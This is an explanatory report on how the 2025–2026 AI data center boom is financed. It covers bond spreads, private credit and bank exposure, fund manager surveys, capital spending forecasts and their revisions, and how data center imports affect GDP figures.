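Investors have begun to charge hyperscalers more to borrow. The ECB found that the spreads on their bonds (the extra yield over a safe government bond) had widened compared with those of other companies with the same credit ratings. The gap grew most for bonds with many years left to run. According to Colliander, the ECB thinks this may mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. A simpler explanation is that the hyperscalers have sold so many bonds that buyers want a discount to buy more. Both could be true, and both fit the larger increase for longer-term bonds.

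The change doesn't amount to a general credit crunch. Spreads on investment-grade bonds as a whole had barely moved since the Fed's previous report, and spreads on riskier, high-yield bonds had risen slightly. Both were still below their long-term medians. But the Fed's data stop on October 28, before the worst falls in AI shares.

Higher spreads alone are unlikely to stop the hyperscalers from spending. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of bonds costs about $3 billion a year, less than half a percent of their capital spending in 2026. The availability of credit matters more. Worldwide AI borrowing fell by about 80 percent between June and September, but four companies raised $50 billion in a single week in early November. Lenders were apparently still willing to finance the strongest borrowers, at least when markets were calm.

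Weaker companies such as CoreWeave, Oracle and SoftBank need lenders to keep supporting them for years, while Meta or Microsoft could slow their spending and pay from existing profits. CoreWeave has to keep refinancing and finding customers as its chips age. Oracle is much larger, but its older software business brings in far less than advertising does at Google or Meta, and it is building for OpenAI under a contract that costs more each year than OpenAI's annualized revenue. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has borrowed to buy shares in OpenAI, so a fall in OpenAI's value would reduce SoftBank's assets but not its debts.

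Private credit is also under some strain. The Fed found that shares in business development companies, which lend to smaller firms and often sell shares to ordinary savers, had lost value. Savers were withdrawing more money than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. These limits keep a fund from having to sell loans in a hurry, but they also make savers less likely to put more money in, which leaves the fund with less to lend. The funds lend to many industries, so not all of the strain is related to AI.

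AI borrowing may also make credit more expensive for other borrowers. The Bank of England thinks the boom's demand for capital might be pushing up interest rates around the world. The ECB warned that the large volume of technology bonds could eventually crowd out governments and other companies, but it saw no clear sign of this yet.

### From a missed payment to a bank

High-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of data center debt and would lose money first if a developer or neocloud defaulted. Many of them have borrowed from banks, so a loss on a data center could spread to the banks.

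Suppose a private credit fund has lent out $200 million, half from its investors and half borrowed from a bank. The bank requires that the fund never owe it more than the investors' stake is worth. If a tenth of the fund's loans become worthless, the investors' stake falls from $100 million to $80 million. The fund still owes the bank $100 million, so it has to repay $20 million, which it does by collecting old loans without making new ones. A 10 percent loss has then reduced its lending by 20 percent, to $160 million, and the companies that can no longer borrow may have nothing to do with AI.

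Estimates of banks' exposure vary widely because they measure different things. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, put banks' direct exposure to private credit at around $220 billion in credit lines, including undrawn amounts. Commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion, according to Shaping Tomorrow. The Fed found close to $1 trillion of exposure at the largest American banks alone, but its figure also covers large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose companies and utilities.

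The Fed's $1 trillion total includes loans to neoclouds as well as much safer credit lines to Microsoft and electricity companies, so it is not a forecast of losses. The Fed considers the banking system sound and includes these exposures in its yearly stress tests. Colliander reports that problem loans made up a record low of 2.2 percent of bank lending in Europe in September. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that banks could suffer through their links with funds and other nonbank lenders even if a fall in AI asset prices did them little direct damage.

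Hedge funds could spread losses faster than private credit funds because they often borrow for short periods against shares and bonds that they can sell immediately. When prices fall, their lenders demand more collateral, and the funds sell whatever they can to raise cash, which pushes prices down further. The Fed found that hedge fund leverage was at its highest level since its data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. In July the American hedge fund Situational Awareness nearly collapsed after its leveraged bets on AI failed, and its assets fell from about $45 billion to $10 billion.

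The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that the damage to AI shares has so far had limited effects on other markets, even though some of its warnings about borrowed money have come true. A bigger shock could force funds to sell government bonds too, which would raise borrowing costs for countries that had no part in the boom.

The ECB compares these arrangements with the years before the 2008 financial crisis. It points to obligations that companies keep off their balance sheets, suppliers that finance their own sales, ratings that investors may not trust, debt that outlasts the assets it paid for, and borrowing outside the banks. As a precedent for the off-balance-sheet obligations, Lichtenberg cites Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its balance sheet to prevent ratings downgrades and forced sales.

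The comparison holds best for hidden obligations, since in both cases a large company stood behind debts that its accounts did not fully show. But Citigroup's vehicles relied on short-term borrowing and could run out of money within weeks if lenders refused to renew it, whereas Hyperion's bondholders can't demand their money back early. The ECB therefore expects a slower process than in 2007 if AI earnings disappoint, with the debt gradually appearing on technology companies' balance sheets and their credit ratings getting worse.

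A slower process gives companies time to cut spending and find new tenants, though it may also let them keep building for longer. The ECB warns that the credit boom could lead to too many data centers and losses for lenders even if AI transforms the economy. Lenders are especially exposed because they earn only the agreed interest if AI does well, but can lose most of the loan if their borrower has built too much.

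## Surveys of buyers, investors and market contacts

Data center lenders will be repaid only if enough companies buy AI and find it worth the price. Statisticians, consultants and academics have surveyed companies on both points. Fund managers and bankers also answer regular polls about the boom, and their decisions to buy or sell can prolong or end it.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey, with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services." The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent that month to nearly 10 percent in August 2025. Late in 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 17 percent. Most of that jump came from the change in wording. For example, a plumbing firm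 that used a chatbot only to write its ads could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Surveys of executives find much higher rates of AI use than the Census Bureau's headline rate. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent said their firms used AI. The Census Bureau's headline rate gives a bakery with four employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000, so it is a poor guide to how much of the economy's work involves AI.

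Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for American businesses, found that about 45 percent of its customers were paying for AI in the autumn of 2025. But young technology firms are overrepresented among Ramp's customers, and its records miss free use and purchases made through other payment systems.

### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

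The best-known survey result of 2025 came from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The paper reported that 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers often turned this into a claim that 95 percent of pilot projects had failed.

The evidence was thin. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organizations, collected 153 questionnaires at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. The 5 percent of organizations that succeeded had put a custom-built AI tool into use with a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. Only 20 percent had piloted such a tool, so about a quarter of those that piloted one succeeded. Organizations did far better with general-purpose chatbots, which 50 percent piloted and 40 percent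 put into use successfully. The project also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in concluding that existing tools fell short.

Later surveys disagree about returns on AI, largely because their respondents and questions differ. In a Wharton School survey of about 800 decision-makers at large American companies, published in October 2025, roughly three-quarters reported a positive return. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in the summer of 2025 and found that 88 percent of their organizations regularly used AI, but only 39 percent could attribute any effect on operating profit to it. When the accounting firm PwC asked 4,454 chief executives that autumn, 56 percent had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and 12 percent had seen both.

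These results can be reconciled. If a $50,000 AI tool saves a legal department $200,000, its manager will correctly report an excellent return, but the chief executive of a company with $5 billion in costs won't notice the saving. Managers who chose the tool also have a reason to call it a success, while chief executives may miss benefits that no one has measured.

More than 80 percent of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although executives expected gains over the next three. This is stronger evidence against large past benefits than the MIT report provides, because the sample is much bigger and the questions cover the whole firm. But all these surveys predate most of this year's growth in AI sales. The combined quarterly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than doubled between the first quarter and the third.

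### From adoption to spending to profit

AI spending can grow a lot without any change in the adoption rate. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees buys each of them a chatbot subscription at $25 a month, for $300,000 a year. The next year it also gives 200 engineers coding agents that cost $500 a month each, which adds $1.2 million. Its AI spending has risen fivefold, but both years it tells the Census Bureau that it uses AI. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, and an adoption survey would have recorded none of that growth.

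Adoption can also rise without much spending. The MIT researchers found that employees at more than 90 percent of the companies they surveyed used personal AI accounts for work, while only 40 percent of the companies had bought an official subscription. A rising adoption rate is therefore useful mainly for estimating how many customers sellers might still win, and it shows little about how much those customers will pay.

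A customer can earn a good return on AI even when the seller loses money. Suppose an insurer pays $60,000 a year for AI that saves it $100,000. If the AI costs $120,000 to supply, the insurer reports a positive return and the supplier loses $60,000. The insurer would stop buying if the supplier charged enough to cover its costs.

Customers may keep buying AI even if it doesn't raise their profits. If every insurer saves $100,000 by using AI and competition forces them all to pass the savings on in lower premiums, none becomes more profitable. But an insurer that gave up AI would have higher costs than its rivals, so it keeps paying. This may be one reason why executives report so little benefit while their companies buy more. Companies may also be paying now for gains they expect later, in which case their spending could fall if the gains don't come.

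Even healthy profits might disappoint shareholders. The ECB warns that current share valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies.

### What fund managers say and what they own

In Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers, 169 participants managing $461 billion responded between November 6 and 12, 2026, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). AI shares had just fallen steeply, and an index of chip stocks was down 27 percent since early October, as Bloomberg reported in the newspaper *Al Bayan* (2026).

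| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Net share of managers overweight in technology | 37% | 12% |
| Managers who call an AI bubble the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |
| Average share of assets held in cash | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The net share of managers overweight in technology fell 25 points, from 37 to 12 percent, the largest one-month drop since June 2006. A manager is overweight if technology makes up more of the fund than of its benchmark index, and the net share is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. Eastmoney cautions that the drop does not mean managers cut technology from 37 to 12 percent of their assets. In a group of 169, it could result from about 42 managers moving from overweight to neutral, even if each sold only a few shares.

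A record net 38 percent also said that companies were investing too much. Bloomberg's headline omits the word "net," which understates the result. If the net figure subtracts those who think companies invest too little, the share who think they invest too much is at least 38 percent and probably higher. The question covers companies' capital spending in general, though, so it only indirectly measures opinion about data centers.

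*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), from the hedge fund site HedgeCo, reports that only 16 percent of fund managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. The bank's strategists summed up the result as "pause AI capex." Investors can't simply impose a pause at Meta or Alphabet, however, because the founders control most of the votes.

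Fifty-two percent of the managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. They could expect this even if they thought a cut was unlikely at any given company. If each of five hyperscalers independently had a 14 percent chance of announcing a cut, the chance that at least one would do so would be 53 percent. Some cuts, like Microsoft's this year, also have nothing to do with demand.

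A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Fund managers who call an AI bubble the biggest tail risk may therefore believe there probably isn't a bubble. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) similarly notes that the managers' answers are opinions and do not establish that a bubble exists.

The increase from 23 to 34 percent also partly reflects a decline in worry about bonds. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that a disorderly rise in bond yields was the most common answer in September and October, at 31 to 33 percent, but that only 13 percent chose it after the American midterm elections. Because managers name a single biggest risk, some of those who had worried most about bonds probably switched to AI without becoming more worried about it.

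In the November 2025 edition of the same survey, 45 percent of managers called an AI bubble the biggest tail risk, a larger share than in November 2026. Hyperscalers then nearly doubled their annual capital spending, so fear of a bubble was a poor guide to when construction would stop.

Managers' portfolios look less cautious than their survey answers. In November, managers were still net overweight in technology, and they considered betting on chip stocks the market's most crowded trade. Only 3 percent predicted a recession. Managers apparently put most of the money from their technology sales into other investments, since they held less cash than in October. *IA*, in the Luxembourg magazine Paperjam, concludes that managers were cautious but had not yet moved out of risky assets.

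These positions are consistent if managers think AI companies will earn less without doing much harm to the economy. That view is reasonable, since by the estimates given earlier a modest fall in AI investment would take only a few tenths of a percentage point off American growth. Their answers about credit are harder to reconcile with it. Asked where a credit event would most likely begin, 38 percent chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30 percent chose private credit, and trouble in either could spread well beyond AI.

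Low cash also leaves funds with little protection if they are wrong. A $1 billion fund with 3.6 percent in cash has $36 million available. If clients withdraw $50 million, it has to sell at least $14 million of investments, perhaps when other funds are selling too.

### The Fed's market contacts

Twice a year, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York ask a small group of professionals at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about threats to the financial system. In the latest round, 87 percent named AI, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The share was 50 percent in the spring and 30 percent in the autumn of 2025. The autumn figure comes from WICPA's *Fed survey*, a summary by a Wisconsin accountants' association.

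| Risk | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 50% | 87% |
| Fall in the prices of risky assets | 35% | 52% |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 20% | 48% |
| Cyberattacks | 20% | 43% |
| Government debt | 30% | 43% |

The samples are very small. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* gives the spring sample as 20 contacts, so 10 of them named AI. All five autumn percentages fit a sample of 23, in which 20 would have named AI. One person's answer would then move the result by more than four points. The change is still too large to be just one or two people changing their minds, but the contacts are not a random sample of investors, and they read much of the same news.

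In the two earlier rounds, staff asked "which shocks, if realized," would do the most harm to the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. The question was about damage rather than probability, so a banker who thought an AI crash very unlikely could still name it. Contacts could also name several risks, and they named each of the five in the table more often than in the spring, so longer lists may explain part of AI's rise.

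The answer "AI" also covers several different dangers. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that drags down the stock market. Only the last two bear on whether the boom can pay for itself. A contact who fears AI-assisted hacking may expect the technology to become very capable. In the spring some respondents worried that widespread adoption of AI would weaken the labor market, a fear that assumes AI succeeds. Adding these answers to worries about share prices produces a high total that doesn't show how many people expect a bust.

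According to 樊, the contacts named AI as a risk most often but thought that cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences.

The Fed's survey is better evidence than Bank of America's in one respect, because November's steep falls can't explain the concern of the Fed's contacts but may well have shaped the fund managers' answers. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* points out that the Fed's contacts answered in September and October, before Nvidia's latest troubles and the midterm elections.

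### Why so many people can suspect a bubble and keep buying

Investors can contribute to a bubble even if they think prices are too high. An investor who thinks a share is worth $60 can pay $100 for it and make money if someone else pays $120 next month. Widespread talk of an AI bubble therefore doesn't rule one out, although people commonly argue that it does.

Another reason professional investors may hold shares they think are too expensive is that they can lose clients if their funds trail the index. Suppose AI companies make up 40 percent of an index and a cautious manager keeps only 30 percent of the fund in them. If AI shares rise 20 percent in a year and everything else rises 5 percent, the index gains 11 percent and the fund 9.5 percent. After two or three such years, clients may leave, even if the manager later turns out to be right. Continued buying is therefore weak evidence that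 investors consider prices fair.

Widespread worry doesn't prove that prices are too high either. Worried investors pay less, so the price may already reflect their fears, and a share that many people distrust can be cheap. Bank of America's strategists, who use their own survey this way, noted in November that the best times to buy technology shares had come after fund managers went underweight, and managers were not yet that pessimistic.

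## Forecasts of spending and how they have fared

Just over half of the fund managers in November's survey expected a hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Market researchers and bank analysts forecast spending in dollars for each year, so their predictions can be compared with what the companies later spent. Until this autumn, the forecasts were nearly always too low. Since then, some forecasters have cut theirs sharply.

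### What each forecast counts

Software Strategies Blog's *AI infrastructure spending forecasts compared* (2026) compares 12 forecasters. The table includes five of them, plus the market research firm TrendForce, whose forecast comes from EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026).

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Servers and storage used for AI | $497 billion | $1.21 trillion in 2030 |
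| Gartner | All data center equipment, without buildings or power | $879 billion | $2.16 trillion in 2030 |
| Goldman Sachs | All capex of the five largest American hyperscalers | about $800 billion | $1.2 trillion in 2027, $1.4 trillion in 2028 |
| TrendForce | All capex of nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion in 2027 |
| Dell'Oro | Equipment and buildings for all data centers | nearly $1 trillion | over $3 trillion in 2030 |
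| Citi | AI-related capex by all companies | $1 trillion | $3.8 trillion in 2030 |

The blog attributes most of the gap between IDC and Citi to what they count. That explains why Citi's figure for 2026 is twice IDC's. But if Citi's figure grew at IDC's rate of 25 percent a year, it would reach only about $2.4 trillion in 2030. Citi expects growth of 40 percent a year, which adds another $1.4 trillion, so the two also disagree about how long the boom will last.

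Multiyear totals are even harder to compare. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States alone will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). Gartner expects $7.5 trillion worldwide, but only from 2025 through 2030. Extending its forecast to 2032 at nearly $2 trillion a year would bring the total above $11 trillion. The ECB cites a figure of $5.5 trillion through 2030. On the consensus path that Vanguard reports, hyperscalers alone would spend almost that much from 2026 through 2030.

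### Three years of forecasts that were too low

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected hyperscaler capex to grow about 20 percent, and both times it grew more than 50 percent, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025 the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, which was $62 billion more than before the companies reported their third-quarter results but only 28 percent above their 2025 spending. Goldman warned that this figure might be as much as $200 billion too low. The consensus rose by more than that, to about $800 billion by August 2026, and Slok and colleagues later put it at $892 billion.

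Analysts also expected growth to slow to 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, cash capex at four American hyperscalers was 108 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Fitzgerald puts the increase at 84 percent for the four largest.

Forecasts for 2027 have changed even more. By August, analysts had raised their initial spending estimates for five hyperscalers by an average of 183 percent, according to a Barron's analysis published by Dow Jones. The average revision over the past decade was 33 percent. Alphabet's estimate rose from $82 billion to $301 billion, while Microsoft's rose by only 78 percent. The average weights each company equally, so Oracle's 262 percent increase counts as much as Amazon's 147 percent, although Amazon spends several times as much.

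A predicted slowdown in spending is weak evidence of an actual one. Analysts have predicted one every year since 2024, and the consensus forecast that spending will be flat after 2027 may be no more accurate.

Correcting for the bias by adding to every forecast would be a mistake, though, because a correction based on the boom years would make the error far larger in the year the boom ends. The final figure for 2026 will be at least 50 percent above the December consensus. An investor who therefore adds 50 percent to the $1.1 trillion consensus for 2027 gets $1.65 trillion. If the companies then spend $1 trillion, the consensus will be too high by $100 billion and the investor's forecast by $650 billion.

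A dozen forecasters' upward revisions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the forecasters watch the same few companies. Dell'Oro nearly doubled its 2030 forecast between January and August, citing the hyperscalers' higher spending plans among its reasons. Software Strategies Blog notes that all the forecasts rely on those plans and that the figures for distant years would probably fall if the plans stopped growing. Companies in a bubble would also spend more than analysts expected, so forecasts of spending that proved too low do not show that analysts have underestimated what the spending will earn.

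Goldman's forecast of $1.2 trillion in spending in 2027 is still above the consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). 金融界's *高盛：美股AI行情进入新阶段，2027年AI资本开支扩张放缓* (2026) reports that Goldman expects AI capex to expand more slowly in 2027, and *Goldman Sachs sieht KI-Investitionstempo 2027 am Gipfel* (2026) reports that the bank sees the pace peaking that year. Both descriptions fit Goldman's September figures, which imply that growth falls from 94 percent in 2026 to 50 percent in 2027, while the annual increase in dollars edges up from about $390 billion to $400 billion. The increase then drops to $200 billion in 2028.

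### The cuts of November and December

In November SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips by 28 percent for 2028, to $758 billion, and by 40 percent for 2030, to $923 billion, EconoTimes reports. The new forecasts still imply growth of about 10 percent a year between 2028 and 2030.

Most of the cut is to SemiAnalysis's forecast for Nvidia, whose revenue from AI chips it now expects to be 22 percent lower in 2027 and 66 percent lower in 2030 than it previously forecast. It left its forecasts for Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028 unchanged. Nvidia sells more to small neoclouds, which now struggle to borrow, while its rival Broadcom can guarantee its own customers' loans.

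On December 7 Bloomberg Intelligence similarly cut its forecast of neocloud spending from 2027 through 2030 to $755 billion, down from $1.27 trillion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). It also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by 2 percent. It expects capex growth to slow from about 40 percent in 2027 to a high single-digit rate in 2028.

The lost neocloud spending averages about $129 billion a year. That severely hurts companies that sell mainly to neoclouds, but it equals only about an eighth of what analysts expect hyperscalers to spend in 2027. CoreWeave, the strongest neocloud, can still raise money. On the day of the cut, it announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion, 中财网 reports.

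The two firms give different reasons. SemiAnalysis puts more weight on the labs' slower sales growth and scarce funding than on construction delays, while Bloomberg Intelligence emphasizes permits, late construction and the cost of capital. The difference matters to owners of existing data centers, who face less competition and can charge higher rents if permits delay new sites, but rents fall at both old and new sites if the labs' sales disappoint.

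SemiAnalysis's explanation is therefore more worrying. But it is based largely on one quarter of AI labs' revenue, and the firm still forecasts higher lab revenue than the consensus.

### Power, parts and permits

Even a company with money and customers can build only as fast as it can get electricity and equipment. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, compared the US data center capacity implied by AI chip sales with the capacity that energy supplies will allow. It found a gap of 63 gigawatts by 2033, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is more than half of the 118 gigawatts of total US capacity that BloombergNEF expects in 2030. If BloombergNEF is right, many of the chips will have to go abroad or wait for power, or customers will order fewer of them.

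Forecasts of worldwide construction also differ widely. The property company JLL expects about 100 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030. The consulting firm Bain expects nearly 150, at a cost of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, according to *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). The difference between the two forecasts would cost about $2 trillion to build at $41 billion per gigawatt, the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus.

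Delays have already changed some forecasts. SemiAnalysis pushed back its forecast for 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity that it had expected to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Campuses of that size would cost about $240 billion. Most of this money will probably still be spent, but later. If chips have already been bought, a year without electricity would leave them idle and earning nothing for a fifth of a five-year useful life.

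Memory is scarce too. Gartner says memory prices have more than doubled in a year and expects the pressure to last through 2027. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, also reports shortages of power equipment and of chip packaging, the step that connects a processor to its memory. Manufacturers can eventually increase the supply of all three, so the shortages are likely to postpone spending and may end just as demand is slowing.

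Local opposition is harder to forecast because an election can change the rules. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何映辰, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence cut its estimates for Microsoft and Amazon partly because policymakers turned toward tighter control of data center construction after November's midterms. SemiAnalysis also expects regulatory setbacks to reduce the capacity that opens in 2028. Parekh cites the *Financial Times* on public backlash and delayed projects, but still expects the industry to build its trillions of dollars of data centers, only more slowly.

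### How much of the growth is higher prices

Shortages can raise capex even while they limit construction, because companies pay more for each machine. Microsoft's managers said about $25 billion of its 2026 spending reflected higher component prices rather than new capacity, according to Software Strategies Blog. That was about a seventh of the $175 billion the company then planned to spend.

TrendForce's forecasts for the whole industry imply that roughly 60 percent of the growth in AI server revenue from 2026 to 2027 would come from more expensive machines. TrendForce expects revenue to rise from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion but shipments to grow only about 36 percent, so the average price would rise by about 41 percent. At the 2026 average price, the extra servers would bring revenue to about $650 billion. The higher average price accounts for the remaining $270 billion.

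Some of that extra money will buy more computing, because next year's racks will hold newer chips that do more work. TrendForce links the higher prices to shortages, especially of memory, but doesn't estimate how much of the increase comes from shortages and how much from better machines. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in a year mainly because it sold more of them, and higher prices contributed less. Across all servers, IDC found that revenue rose 52 percent in the second quarter while the number sold rose 15 percent, which implies that the average price rose about 32 percent.

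Spending driven by higher prices can fall without any loss of computing power. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Broadcom's 2026–2030 revenue from custom AI chips by 11 percent because it expects high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into the chips, to get cheaper. It did not change its forecast of the number of chips. Cheaper memory would help companies that buy chips later, but those that bought at peak prices would have to compete with them while still recovering the higher cost.

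### What the spending would have to earn

In 2023 David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated how much revenue AI would need to pay for itself. He took Nvidia's annual sales of AI chips, doubled them to include the other costs of a data center, and doubled the result again to leave the company using the chips a 50 percent margin. By this method, one year's chips had to bring in $200 billion of revenue. In 2024 the same method gave $600 billion. Nvidia's data center sales were $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and at that pace the method gives about $1.4 trillion.

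Bain (2025) estimated that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and would fall $800 billion short. A year later, Bain raised the requirement to $6 trillion a year by 2031. It got the new figure by dividing the $1.5 trillion of capex it expects in 2031 by 25 percent, the share of revenue it assumes capex will represent, in line with trends among cloud providers.

The result depends heavily on that ratio. If capex were 40 percent of revenue, the industry would need only $3.75 trillion. Amazon's cloud unit currently spends more on capex than it takes in, so 25 percent fits a much more mature business. An industry that is still growing fast can reasonably invest a larger share of its revenue, as long as lenders and shareholders accept it.

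Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year, leaving at least $4.2 trillion to come from other sources. It suggests that about $200 billion could come from chatbots that carry advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and industrial automation, and $900 billion from robots and simulations. These add up to about $1.5 trillion, so the other $2.7 trillion would have to come from products that barely exist, such as AI-designed drugs and materials. Quinn (2026) therefore argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* that higher productivity alone can't justify the investment.

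Gartner (2026) estimates that data center owners must earn $8.5 trillion in total by the end of 2030 to cover announced capex, financing costs and a 12 percent return on invested capital. It expects AI revenue attributable to the data centers to be at most $3.6 trillion. Gartner warns that owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by then if spending continues at its current pace. Cooter (2026) reports in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that Gartner also expects more than 80 percent of neoclouds to stop operating independently.

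The main objection is that 2030 is too early to judge whether the spending has paid off. A data center that opens in late 2030 will have cost billions and earned almost nothing by the end of that year, however profitable it later becomes. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner itself doesn't rule out a 12 percent return, but expects owners to reach it at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

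A fairer test is whether owners will have earned enough by 2030 to be on course for a 12 percent return over the life of their equipment. The table below, in trillions of dollars, assumes that capex is $0.5 trillion in 2025 and $1 trillion in 2026, then rises evenly to $1.8 trillion in 2030, which matches Gartner's total. It also assumes that everything starts earning the year after purchase and that running costs are a fifth of revenue. The annual charge and the mix of chips and buildings are the same as those used earlier.

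| | Chips last five years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Income needed by 2030, after running costs | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Revenue needed by 2030 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Shortfall against Gartner's $3.6 trillion | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The remaining shortfall is far smaller than the $4.9 trillion in Gartner's comparison, and it depends on Gartner's assumption that at most 30 percent of AI revenue reaches the owners of the infrastructure. Since $3.6 trillion is 30 percent of $12 trillion, each extra ten percentage points would bring the owners $1.2 trillion. (Hong's figure of $4.4 trillion for all AI revenue "by 2030" is probably for that year alone.) Anthropic spent 48 percent of its revenue on computing in the second quarter, so 30 percent may be too low for the labs. It could still be right on average, because some AI revenue goes to businesses that need little computing, such as consulting firms that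 advise on AI.

Goldman's estimate of the revenue needed is much lower, at about $300 billion a year from AI for the five hyperscalers. This would cover depreciation and running costs on their 2026 spending only, with no return for shareholders. Goldman estimates that AI has so far raised annual cloud revenue only about $70 billion above its earlier trend, which is about $230 billion short of the amount needed.

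Citi is more optimistic. It calculates that hyperscalers earn a cash return of about 30 percent a year on the capital they invest in infrastructure. If this is cash before depreciation, it would be just enough for chips that last five years, which must bring in about 28 percent of their cost each year to earn a 12 percent annual return. Chips that last only three years would bring in 90 percent of their cost in total.

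## What the national accounts attribute to AI

Data center spending counts toward GDP when it happens, whether or not the owners earn the money back. But GDP measures what a country produces, and most of the equipment in an American data center comes from abroad. Estimates of AI's share of American growth in early 2025 range from only a small part to nearly all of it, mainly because economists treated imports differently.

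### How much of $100 stays in the country

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*, where *C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government purchases, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. A data center's building, equipment and software all count as investment. Servers made abroad also count as imports, which are subtracted, so the two entries cancel out and GDP is unchanged.

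The table breaks down $100 of spending on an American data center. The spending split is for 2024 and comes from CCIA, a technology trade association. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) puts the import share at about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction.

| | Spending | Imports | Added to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and storage | $68 | $61 | $7 |
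| Networking equipment | $10 | $8 | $2 |
| Building, power and cooling | $22 | $2 | $20 |
| Total | $100 | $71 | $29 |

GDP rises by only $29 for every $100 spent. More than two-thirds of that comes from the building and its power and cooling systems, although they make up less than a quarter of the spending. The $29 may be too high, because builders also import electrical and cooling equipment. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of the spending, which leaves $25, and he thinks the true import share could be higher.

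Official statistics could also understate how much of the spending stays in the country. The price of an imported server includes Nvidia's profit on a chip it designed in California. Those earnings should appear as American exports of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may not record them fully. If $20 of the $71 were payment for American chip design and the statistics missed all of it, the true addition to GDP would be $49.

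### Nearly all of growth, or a fifth of it

Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, calculated in September 2025 that without investment in information processing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown at an annualized rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Fortune 2025). S&P Global attributed 80 percent of growth in private domestic demand over the same months to data centers and other high-tech spending. Both figures are gross, so they count everything companies bought, including imports. S&P Global's measure also leaves out trade, government and inventories, so its 80 percent is not a share of GDP growth.

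Carpinelli and colleagues start from the same kind of investment and subtract imports of computers and their parts. In the first quarter of 2025, companies' computer purchases rose at an annualized rate of 104 percent, while computer imports rose at 236 percent. Subtracting imports cuts technology investment's contribution to that quarter's growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The study puts the net contribution at around 20 percent of growth over the first nine months of 2025, though its rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. Consumer spending contributed far more in the second and third quarters.

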